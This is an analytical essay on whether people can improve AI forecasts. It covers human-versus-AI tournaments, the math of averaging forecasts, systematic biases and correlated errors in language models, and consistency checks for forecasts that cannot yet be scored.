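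Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to the claim of parity. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Warren Hatch asks for a contest in which both sides answer the same questions at the same time with the same information. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams, which makes them more accurate. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, since it owns the trademark on "Superforecaster" and is building its own AI forecasting tools. But the institute also raises the company's main objection, that the baseline is old.

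Good Judgment also suspects that some systems mostly copy the market. ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent price for each market question, and the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus compares runs of the benchmark's own baseline models with and without the price. Their median score was 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. Repeating the price would have scored about 70.9. The superforecasters also saw prices, and nobody outside the companies that build the leading systems knows how much those systems rely on them.

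### Live tournaments

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, holds tournaments in which people and AIs answer the same questions. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters competed against the best bots in its FutureEval series. The *FutureEval Spring Results* cover 99 shared questions on topics from elections to technology. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, combined each side's forecasts into a team forecast, and scored the teams against each other.

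The professionals won narrowly. The bot team's average score was −1.25, where zero is a tie, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37 and a p-value of 0.247. In the second quarter of 2025, its score had been −20.03, with an interval from −28.63 to −11.41. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists the professionals' winning margins in the three tournaments before that as 11.3, 8.9 and 17.7 points. So the gap showed no clear trend over those four tournaments before nearly closing in this one.

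Individual bots were further behind. Nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot, though Metaculus considers the comparison between teams more rigorous. The professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would overtake its professionals by mid-2027.

AIs took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition that ended in September 2026, the Hindustan Times reported. It was the first time an AI had won. In July, Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of an AI win at 15%, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. One man in Texas built the winning bot, and he says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

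A cup shows less about the best humans than FutureEval does, because they don't necessarily enter. Luck also matters a good deal over about fifty questions in a season. In the spring cup, people took the first two places and an AI from the start-up Preseen came third. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with Preseen, calls such successes "exhibition results", although its author thinks AI is now close to human performance.

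### Equal forecasters can correct each other

If an AI and a person are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts will improve on both, unless they always agree. Let p be the AI's probability, q the person's, and y the outcome, coded 0 or 1. Then

((p + q)/2 − y)² = ½(p − y)² + ½(q − y)² − ¼(p − q)².

When two forecasters' predictions are averaged, the Brier score of the average equals the mean of their two scores minus a quarter of the mean squared difference between their forecasts. If both score 0.10 and their forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, for a mean squared difference of 0.04, the average scores 0.09. The formula follows from algebra, so it holds whatever biases the forecasters have.

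So an AI at exact parity with a person is *not* efficient relative to her, as long as they sometimes disagree and she can see its forecast. As the earlier examples showed, she doesn't even have to be its equal. Write B_A and B_H for the Brier scores of the AI and the human, and D for the mean squared difference between their forecasts. The best weight for the human's forecast, with the rest going to the AI's, is

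w = ½ − (B_H − B_A)/(2D).

The weight is positive whenever her score is worse than the AI's by less than D. In the example, the AI scores 0.10, so her forecast gets positive weight if she scores better than 0.14. If the two forecasts typically differed by only 5 percentage points, D would be 0.0025, and she would have to score better than 0.1025.

Nobody can calculate w for the superforecasters and the leading systems on ForecastBench, because D requires forecasts on the same questions. FutureEval's professionals and bots did forecast the same questions, so w can be calculated for them. Metaculus's comparison of team sizes shows the same effect among bots. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Adding many weaker bots beyond that made the team's score worse.

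### Adding people to the AI

The clearest case in which people didn't improve on AI forecasts comes from *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), a draft paper on a study led by the University of Michigan. AI models and people predicted which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, while the fundraising was still under way. They all worked from the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words.

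About 20 language models each compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order, and each model's answers were used to produce a ranking. A group of 346 managers split the same comparisons between them. Three investors with business-school training ranked all 30 projects by hand, on camera and without using the internet. The researchers registered the predictions before the results were known.

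Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a ranking that had a correlation of 0.74 with the true one, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The best investor reached 0.45, the managers together 0.19, and the worst investor 0.04. When Csaszar and colleagues combined Gemini's ranking with the best investor's, the correlation fell to 0.67. They warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a human check on a better machine only adds noise.

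Equal weighting lowered the result, but giving the investor a much smaller weight might have helped. The published figures allow a rough check. If the combination was a simple average of the two rankings, a result of 0.67 implies that the rankings had a correlation of about 0.58 with each other. At that correlation, the investor's best weight is only about 5%, and using it would hardly change Gemini's result. (If the correlation had been only 0.2, the same average would have reached about 0.77 and beaten Gemini.) The available data therefore suggest that Gemini was close to efficient relative to this investor.

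In a regression of the true ranking on the two predicted ones, the investor's coefficient would be about 0.03 and Gemini's about 0.72. But with only thirty projects, the standard error of the investor's coefficient would be about 0.16, so the investor's ranking may have added useful information or deserved a negative weight. Gemini was also the best of about 20 models, and Csaszar and colleagues chose it after seeing the results, so the optimizer's curse applies to its correlation of 0.74. On a second set of 26 projects, which only AI models ranked, the models' order of accuracy had a correlation of just 0.54 with their order on the first set.

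The design also removed one of the main reasons a person might be able to correct an AI, because the investors knew nothing about the projects that Gemini didn't. They could contribute only their judgement. Outside such experiments, people can call a source, visit a factory, or read web pages that, according to Telling the Future, AI forecasters sometimes still fail to open.

### Results that point the other way

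Larger studies have found that a weaker forecaster can improve a stronger one's forecasts, although the AI was the weaker forecaster in most of them. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) used 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a prediction market, a crowd of forecasters or, in about a tenth of cases, a statistical model. Four language models then answered the questions without seeing that forecast.

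After a correction for miscalibration, the existing forecasts had a Brier score of 0.0757. The best language model's score was about 25% worse. Still, combining the models' forecasts with the existing ones, using weights learned only from questions that had already resolved, improved on the existing forecasts by 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 4.9%). The models helped because, when they disagreed with the existing forecasts, they tended to differ in the direction of the actual outcome. They helped more on questions where few people had traded or forecast.

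When the researchers showed a model the existing forecast before it made its own, the benefit of combining the two fell by about half. A forecaster who has seen another forecast moves towards it and so has less to add.

The four models were small by the standards of 2026, and Tiwari and colleagues asked them about events that had already happened. They used questions dated at least a month after each model's training data ended, but they can't rule out that some answers had leaked into the training data. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a more capable system, found the same pattern. On questions from heavily traded markets, the AI had a Brier score of 0.1258 and the market price had 0.1106. A combination of the two beat both, so the traders and the AI could each have improved on the other's forecasts.

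*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) compares how much human and AI forecasts add to a market price. It applies a version of the encompassing test to 370,972 ForecastBench forecasts made between 2024 and 2026, measuring how much better a statistical model fits outcomes when it uses the forecast as well as the price. Adding a language model's forecast raised the probability assigned to the actual outcome by about 0.1% on average, while adding a superforecaster's raised it by about 9%. Newer language models did no better than older ones.

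The superforecasters took part in July 2024. If the AIs of that time added almost nothing to the market price and the superforecasters added 9%, then the superforecasters could also have improved on any combination of the price and an AI's forecast. This is the most direct evidence that the best humans could once correct AI forecasts of world events, but it is weak evidence about the systems of 2026. The 9% figure comes from 23 superforecasters and 56 market questions in a single round, and most of the AI forecasts come from general-purpose models without the research tools that the leading entries use. The analysis has not been peer reviewed, and its authors build forecasting systems themselves.

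It also seems to conflict with the 3.35% improvement that Tiwari and colleagues found. The results may differ because the markets did. Their models helped least in markets with many participants, and Vaticinus looked at what AIs add to a liquid price. If a price already reflects most public information, a model that reads the same news can add little to it.

### When the errors coincide

The gain from averaging human and AI forecasts depends on how correlated their errors are. For two unbiased and equally accurate forecasters, averaging halves the mean squared error if their errors are independent, but reduces it by only 10% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8.

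In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) found that human and AI prediction errors were positively correlated on forecasting and social science benchmarks. Asking the models to focus on factors that others might have missed weakened the correlation but didn't reliably remove it.

They also prove that positively correlated errors are a particular problem for someone who isn't sure how good the other forecaster is. Suppose a person knows her own accuracy, but knows only that the AI's forecasts track the truth to at least some minimum degree. If their errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, some small adjustment towards the AI's forecast is certain to help on average. If the errors are positively correlated, there may be no such adjustment unless the AI's minimum is high or her own errors are large. The same reasoning applies when an AI has a long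 record and someone is deciding whether to adjust its forecasts using a person's.

This may be one reason people do badly when they combine forecasts intuitively. Byun and Wilder cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AIs working together typically fail to outperform the better of the two alone. Such results show that people often can't work out the right correction in their heads, but an institution with a record of both sides' past forecasts could still calculate one.

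An experiment in which an AI helps people forecast can show whether people improve on the AI's forecasts only if it compares the assisted people with the AI alone. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a preregistered study in which AI assistance made people more accurate, even when the researchers had told the assistant to be overconfident. Without that comparison, the result shows only that an AI can improve people's forecasts.

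An observer may also do better by consulting a second AI than a person. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found that many leading models make highly correlated forecasts, so that asking another similar model adds little. The best combinations included models such as Grok 4, whose forecasts were less like the others'. (One co-author, Toby Shevlane, co-founded Mantic, a company that sells AI forecasts.)

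### If most of the future is unpredictable

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists sceptical of near-term superintelligence, predict that AI will never meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, they argue that much of the error in forecasting is irreducible because the events themselves are partly random, and that humans are already close to the limit of possible accuracy.

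The near-tie in FutureEval fits this prediction, but it fits equally well with the view that AI is passing through human level and will keep improving. Scott Alexander, who generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, says he has found no decisive refutation and expects to have a good idea of the answer within a year. None of the tournaments isolates geopolitical questions, and the cup's winners didn't have to beat a team of the best humans.

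People may be unable to correct an AI's forecasts even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. Suppose that the best possible forecasts, given everything anyone could find out in time, would score 0.150, and that human experts score 0.160. No AI can lead the experts by more than 0.010. If an AI scores 0.155, people can improve its score by at most 0.005. They might be able to do so if, for instance, the AI always overrated incumbents' chances, or they might have no idea where its remaining errors lay. If an AI scored 0.150, nobody could improve its forecasts, even though it would lead the experts by only 0.010.

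Disagreement between good forecasters can show how far they are from the limit of accuracy. If a person and an AI had both reached it, they would give the same probabilities. If both have a Brier score of 0.10 but their forecasts typically differ by 20 points, averaging the forecasts gives a score of 0.09, so the best achievable score is 0.09 or lower. A tournament in which humans and AIs forecast the same questions could therefore test whether the remaining error is irreducible, as well as decide a winner, provided the organisers published how far apart the forecasts were.

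### What trading profits show

Some AI forecasters bet real money. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market, and the Hindustan Times calls this the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. Another start-up, FutureSearch, reports that a $100,000 portfolio on the same market gained 6% between June and September 2026, from bets on questions where its AI's forecast differed from the market price. A founder also told Alexander that his company was beating the stock market by 25%.

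These figures come from the firms, which sell forecasts and so have a reason to publicise their successes. People whose bots lost money are less likely to mention it, and $35 is a small stake to lose. A gain of $6,000 over one summer could be luck.

If the profits do reflect skill, they show that some market prices had errors these systems could predict. Finding those errors may not have required much insight. Alexander suggests that an AI can check hundreds of small markets a week for mispricings that would each take a person hours to find and earn only a few thousand dollars. The man who made nearly $2 million told him he couldn't do it again, because his AI had already taken the easy profits and rivals with similar AIs were competing for the rest.

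A bettor can also choose when to bet, so a system that is right about a few neglected markets can make money even if its forecasts on other questions are worse than the market's. Even on the questions it bets on, a profit shows only that its forecast used some information the price didn't reflect. The price may still have reflected information that the forecast lacked, as it did in *AIA Forecaster*, where combining the two was more accurate than either alone.

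## Which way language models err, and how this changes with scale

A person who knows which way an AI tends to err can correct its forecasts without making her own. Researchers have found several such tendencies in language models. Larger models make fewer errors overall, but their remaining errors can be more consistent.

### A lean towards "yes"

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. On average, GPT-4o overestimated it by 0.118, Claude by 0.071 and Gemini by 0.140.

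These older models worked only from each question's title and background text, without searching for news. Their training data may also have included some of the answers, since some questions resolved as early as 2019. Spiro flagged 27.1% of the questions as likely leaks because all three models were right and more than 95% confident. On the rest, the models' Brier scores were between 0.21 and 0.25, and always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. But this filter removes only questions that the models got right, so it probably makes them look worse than they were.

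A reader who knew of the lean could have corrected it. Subtracting Gemini's average lean, 0.140, from each of its forecasts would have lowered its Brier score on the full set by 0.140², from 0.182 to about 0.162. Correcting each of the other models for its own lean would have lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.183 to 0.169 and Claude's from 0.161 to 0.156. The average lean accounted for only 3% to 11% of the models' squared error. The combined forecasts of Metaculus's users scored 0.084, though the users could follow the news and the models couldn't.

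The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that they act as a single oracle with some noise. Part of that correlation is automatic, because every model's error on a question includes the same outcome. The errors of two forecasters who knew the true probabilities would have a correlation of 1. Still, a second model did little to correct the first. By Spiro's figures, the average of the three models' forecasts would have scored about 0.150, only slightly better than Claude alone, and would still have leaned towards "yes" by 0.11.

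The models may have learned some of their biases from people, who are less likely to notice biases they share. On questions that resolved before ChatGPT's launch, the models' biases across five topics correlated at 0.87 with those of Metaculus's users. But five topics is a very small sample, and the correlation on later questions was −0.28.

Newer models' errors also lean in one direction or the other. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) gave 16 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, sixty invented scenarios and asked for two probabilities in each, such as the probability that a student passes an exam and the probability that she doesn't. The two answers should add up to 100%, but GPT-5.4's added up to 110% on average. The average total was 4 to 17 points too high for 14 of the models, 5 points too low for Claude Opus 4.6, and 8 points too low for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

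I don't think the total measures optimism, though Cho and Koshiyama call the 14 models optimistic and the other two pessimistic. A model that gave every student a 70% chance of passing and a 30% chance of failing would get a perfect total of 100%, even if only half of them passed. A total of 110% means that the model's answers are 5 points too high on average over the two wordings, whatever the true probabilities are. This error is closer to Spiro's lean towards "yes" than to a preference for good outcomes.

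### What happens when models read the news

Searching for news can strengthen this lean, even though it should help a forecaster. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) on 500 ForecastBench questions, 15% of which resolved "yes". When the models could retrieve articles, their average forecast rose from 0.20 with no articles to 0.46 with three to five.

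Part of this rise could reflect differences between questions that get a lot of coverage and questions that get none. But Lu and Zhang also found a stronger lean with retrieval than without it on the same 500 questions. With retrieval, the average forecast of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, rose from 0.33 to 0.49, and its Brier score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250, possibly because newspapers write about things that might happen far more often than they report that nothing has changed.

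The articles did contain useful information, since the model got slightly better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones. But its forecasts were 0.34 too high on average. A reader who knew this from its record could have kept the information and subtracted 0.34 from each forecast, which would have cut the Brier score from 0.250 to about 0.134. Nearly half of the model's squared error was predictable in this way. Lu and Zhang lowered the score to 0.184 by telling the model to pay attention to how often such events happen and by giving it fewer, more relevant articles.

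The leading forecasting systems are much stronger than these models and may handle news better. But these models show that a forecaster can gain information and become easier to correct at the same time.

### Bias, information and noise

A forecaster can be biased, be noisy, or lack the information to tell likely events from unlikely ones. In 2021, the statistician Ville Satopää and colleagues developed a method for estimating how much of the difference between two forecasters' Brier scores comes from each of these problems.

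Suppose the answer is "yes" to 80% of one kind of question and 20% of another, and there are equally many of each. A forecaster who can tell the two kinds apart says 80% or 20% and scores 0.16. If she adds 10 points to every forecast, the bias raises her score to 0.17. Noise that adds or subtracts 10 points at random also raises it to 0.17. A forecaster who can't tell the two kinds apart does best by always saying 50%, and scores 0.25.

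An observer can remove a forecaster's bias if she has a record of past forecasts and outcomes, and she can reduce the noise by asking the same forecaster several times and averaging the answers. But to make up for the forecaster's missing information, she has to be able to tell the two kinds of question apart herself.

Satopää's method assumes that the forecasts follow a normal distribution after a suitable transformation, so its results are estimates. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), including Satopää, used it in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* to compare ways of training a forecaster. They trained five copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions about news events, using a different scoring rule as the reward for each copy. All five rules are proper, meaning that they reward honest probabilities, but they differ in which mistakes they penalize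 most. For example, the logarithmic rule heavily penalizes confident forecasts that turn out wrong, while the Beta(8,8) rule mostly rewards accuracy near 50%.

On 965 new questions, the untrained model's Brier score was 0.186. The last three columns of this table give the estimated contribution of each source of error to the improvement, as a percentage of the untrained model's estimated score. A negative figure means training made that source of error worse.

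| Scoring rule used in training | Brier score | From less bias | From less noise | From more information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 6.1% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Brier | 0.165 | 5.8% | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 6.4% | −0.4% | 2.2% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 6.6% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 3.7% | −1.6% | 3.7% |

Lower bias accounted for more than half of the net improvement under every rule, so training mainly removed errors that a reader with a record of the model's forecasts could have removed too. Readers could also have reduced the noise without training by taking the median of five answers, which improved the untrained model's score from 0.186 to 0.179.

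The models trained on the logarithmic and Brier rules got almost the same score, but the Brier model had learned more about which events were likely, while the logarithmic model gave steadier forecasts. An observer can therefore need to correct different kinds of error in two equally accurate models. Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times for these two rules, and this contrast held up, although small differences in overall accuracy did not. They trained the other three models only once, and all the results come from a single base model.

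### Calibration before and after post-training

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, a stage called pre-training. In post-training, they teach it to follow instructions, reason through problems and give answers people like. Only pre-training directly rewards the model for getting probabilities right.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that pre-training should produce a kind of calibration without anyone aiming for it. Suppose you ask a model the same question many times, and 70% of its answers mean the same thing, however they are worded. If the model is calibrated in this sense, such answers are right about 70% of the time. The argument resembles the theorem linking low error to multicalibration. If the model's confidence were off in some simple way, a small adjustment would make it better at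 predicting text.

For this to work, the model must be able to predict from the question alone which answers it is likely to give. Step-by-step reasoning can break this condition, because the model may not be able to predict what answer its reasoning will reach. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its answers, can also break calibration, because the model is no longer learning to match the probabilities of text.

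An older comparison fits part of this prediction. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that the pre-trained version of Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 was well calibrated on individual wordings of a question, and that the answers of the version trained for conversation depended more on the phrasing.

Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven models before and after post-training, again checking whether the probabilities of opposite outcomes added up to 100%. The total fell for all five Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, by 6 to 16 points. It rose for all four of Meta's Llama models, by 15 to 41 points. One Qwen model went from 16 points too high to almost exactly right, while another went from 12 points too low to 21 points too low. (The two largest Llama models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time before post-training, so their figures are less reliable.)

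So post-training doesn't push every model in the same direction, and an observer has to learn separately which way each model errs. Reinforcement learning doesn't always harm calibration, either. When Turtel and colleagues rewarded their model with the logarithmic scoring rule, the average gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened fell from 0.110 to 0.043. That model had already been through ordinary post-training, so rewarding accuracy can apparently repair some of the damage, or at least improve the model's calibration.

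### Whether larger models err more consistently

Larger models have a smaller directional bias in some families but not in all. In Cho and Koshiyama's tests, OpenAI's smaller model overshot by 13 points and its larger one by 10, and Google's models showed a similar but smaller difference. Mistral's larger model overshot by more than its smaller one. Anthropic's smallest model also overshot, but its two larger models gave totals that were too low.

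Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured consistency by asking models each question at least 30 times and splitting the error into squared bias and variance. Squared bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. They call a model's errors "incoherent" when variance makes up most of the total.

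To study the effect of size, they tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice general-knowledge questions. They judged a question's difficulty by how long the largest model reasoned about it, since models made more errors on questions that led to longer reasoning. As the models grew, their errors on easy questions became more systematic. On the hardest questions, the share of systematic error stayed the same or fell, although this trend was noisy.

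Larger models made fewer errors on both kinds of question. The systematic share of the error can still rise even as systematic error falls. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16, while a larger one has 0.02 of each. The total error falls from 0.20 to 0.04, and the squared bias, which is the systematic part, halves. But the systematic share rises from 20% to 50% because the variance falls eightfold.

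Suppose the squared bias falls with model size N as N^(−a) and the variance as N^(−b). The ratio of variance to squared bias is then proportional to N^(a−b). As N grows, nearly all the remaining error eventually becomes systematic if b is larger than a, or variance if a is larger. Hägele and colleagues found that the squared bias fell at similar rates on easy and hard questions, but the variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones.

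Averaging a model's answers increases the systematic share of its error, as a fast-falling variance does. Averaging 16 independent answers from the small model in the example cuts the variance from 0.16 to 0.01 but leaves the squared bias at 0.04, so 80% of the remaining error is systematic. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern by averaging up to 32 answers from o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and the bias didn't change.

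Longer reasoning was associated with more variance in all the models they tested, including o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. This was true even when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. They expect that very capable systems doing complex work will often fail inconsistently, more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. The models they tested are now more than a year old, and a system that checked its own work could have much less variance.

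A systematic error in this sense isn't necessarily predictable. If a model always answers B to a question whose answer is C, its error is entirely systematic, but a person who doesn't know the answer can't correct it. She can predict the error only if it fits a pattern she recognises from other questions, such as the lean towards "yes". A model whose systematic errors had no recognisable pattern could still be efficient relative to her. She can reduce variance, which has no direction, by asking again.

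Hägele and colleagues identify one source of bias that greater capability might not reduce: training that rewards something other than what the developers intended, as with the faulty laboratory's rock dates. They worry that this source would come to dominate as the others shrink. Their experiments couldn't show whether this happens, because the tasks had clear right answers.

### Errors that different models share

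Another model might notice a model's mistakes even if a person can't, but this is less likely if strong models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. On the first, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the second, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

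Models from the same company or with the same design agreed more often. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. It sorted 130 models into five bands of ability and compared each model with models from other developers in its band. The models' mistakes became more similar from the weakest band to the strongest.

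Some wrong answers may be more tempting than others, which could produce this result without any special connection between the models. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed data from the same leaderboards using a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. They treated each answer option separately so that the method could also account for tempting wrong answers. Most of the excess agreement then disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

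This may have removed too much, because the method estimates which options are tempting from the models' own answers. If every model has the same weakness, the method counts the affected questions as difficult. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, those models seemed almost uncorrelated. The correlation reappeared as they added models from other companies. Jo and colleagues can't tell whether the leaderboard models share few unusual errors or share so many that the method can't detect them.

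Whether a shared error comes from the question or from the models matters less for efficiency, because models that all choose the same wrong option can't correct each other. A person who isn't drawn to that option can correct them, but she would lose this advantage if the models had learned the mistake from people like her.

A model can add more to a combined forecast than its accuracy suggests if its predictions differ from those of the other models. Aitchison and colleagues searched for the best combination of five forecasts, drawn from five models, on 113 questions. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model, but leaving it out lowered the combined score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because either could replace the other. Two of the five forecasts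 in the best combination came from a copy of GPT-OSS-120B that they had trained for forecasting, so specialised training may also produce useful disagreement.

### Underestimates of AI progress

Forecasters, both human and AI, have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve. In a recent example, Metaculus users gave an AI a 15% chance of winning the cup in 2026. This pattern may not mean that anyone can now correct such forecasts by expecting faster progress.

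Two possible causes suggest that this bias is real. People may assume that AI will keep improving at its past rate and miss an acceleration. A language model learns about AI from text that was months old when its training ended, so it may underrate the systems that exist when someone asks it for a forecast. If these causes persist, the next forecast will probably be too low as well.

But many of the misses may have had the same cause. Suppose forecasters predict scores on 20 AI benchmarks, and each score is equally likely to come out above or below their forecast. If the results were independent, the chance of 18 or more coming out above the forecast would be about 1 in 5,000. If a single new training method raised all the scores together, the 20 misses would be closer to one observation than to 20. They would show that the forecasters hadn't foreseen the new method, but they would be weak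 evidence about whether the forecasters will underestimate future progress.

Misses in separate years are better evidence, especially if forecasters had time to learn from each one before making the next forecast. As in Samuelson's theorem, a forecaster who uses everything she knows shouldn't be able to predict which way she will revise her estimate. If the expected date of a milestone moves earlier every year, an observer who noticed the trend could have moved it earlier in advance. But four yearly revisions would all go in the same direction one time in eight even if each was equally likely to go either way.

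Forecasters can also learn about the bias themselves. If they have already raised their forecasts to allow for it, an observer who raises them again will be correcting for the same bias a second time.

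## Checking efficiency where answers are late or missing

A track record can reveal a bias only on questions whose answers are known. If an AI gives a 30% chance that fusion will supply a tenth of the world's electricity by 2060, nobody can score the forecast for decades. But an observer can find some errors without the answers if the AI's forecasts contradict each other or change in a direction she could have predicted.

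### Forecasts that contradict each other

Suppose an AI gives a 60% chance that a bill will pass and a 60% chance that it won't. The true probabilities add up to 100%, so the two forecasts are 20 percentage points too high in total. Someone who knows nothing about politics can improve them by lowering each to 50%. Whether or not the bill passes, the AI's forecasts have squared errors of 0.16 and 0.36, which average 0.26, while the corrected forecasts average 0.25. The AI is therefore not efficient relative to that person.

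In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this idea into a general method. They look for questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, and check whether a model's answers are related in that way. If they aren't, at least one answer is wrong, though the check may not show which.

They began with Leela Chess Zero, whose evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game. Yet in 20.2% of 200,000 such positions, Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.05, and in 0.09% it changed by more than 0.5. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, but a 0% chance after Black played the move Leela recommended.

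A novice can detect these errors without knowing who is winning. She can also reduce them by averaging the evaluations. When two evaluations differ by 0.5, the squared error of their average is 0.0625 lower than the mean of their two squared errors. Giving Leela eight times as much search cut the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

Fluri and colleagues then tested two OpenAI language models on 380 forecasting questions and their variants. They scored each inconsistency from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong:

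| Check | What should hold | GPT-3.5 Turbo, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | The forecast 100-metre world record never gets slower in later years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

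GPT-4 did much better on the simple checks but only slightly better on Bayes' rule. When the researchers told it to answer each question together with its opposite, its strong negation failures fell to 2.9% but its paraphrase failures rose to 17.3%, so reducing one kind of contradiction evidently doesn't make a model's answers consistent overall.

The method also works where people dispute the right answer. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to decide whether 1,560 criminal suspects should get bail. In 78 cases, the model denied bail but would have granted it if the suspect's record had been worse.

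### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured inconsistency by how much money a trader could make from it. They treated the AI's probabilities as prices that the trader can move. If she moves the price of an event from p to p′, she receives log(p′/p) dollars if the event happens and log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) dollars if it doesn't, where a negative amount is a loss. In the example of the bill, she moves both prices from 60% to 50%. She loses about 18 cents on the outcome that happens and gains about 22 cents on the one that doesn't, so she is guaranteed a profit of 4 cents.

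Ten checks were applied to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A model failed a check if the trader could make at least 1 cent, which is the profit available when a model gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed more than half of the negation checks.

More consistent forecasters also tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation between overall inconsistency and the Brier score ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. The most informative check compared the probability of two events both happening with the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. On the trading measure, its correlation with the Brier score was 0.92 for questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 for questions based on news articles. The negation check was much less reliable,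 with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36 on the same two sets of questions.

Better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate, as Paleka and colleagues acknowledge. When they corrected a model's forecasts to remove one kind of contradiction, the forecasts became more consistent on that check, but not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate. The guaranteed gain may have been too small to notice. If the forecasts for an event and its opposite add up to 110%, correcting the total improves their average Brier score by only 0.0025. A model can also pass several checks by answering 50% to everything.

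Even so, a check can rank forecasters years before the answers arrive. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028. The simplest ones may be easy for current systems. De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI forecasting agents now understand that probabilities add up to 100%, though this is his impression and he works with a company that builds such agents. GPT-5.4 gave opposite outcomes probabilities that added up to 110% on average, which suggests that a language model without such a company's additions can still fail.

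### Changes of mind that someone could foresee

If a forecaster is efficient, nobody can predict which way it will revise its forecasts, just as nobody can predict which way Samuelson's prices will move. Suppose an AI answers 200 unrelated questions, and its forecasts average 40% in January and 50% in June. The two averages can't both be right, so the AI was biased in at least one of those months. If its forecasts drift like this every year, an observer can predict the next change. Such a drift is clearer evidence of bias than a drift in share prices, which may only reflect the return investors need for bearing risk.

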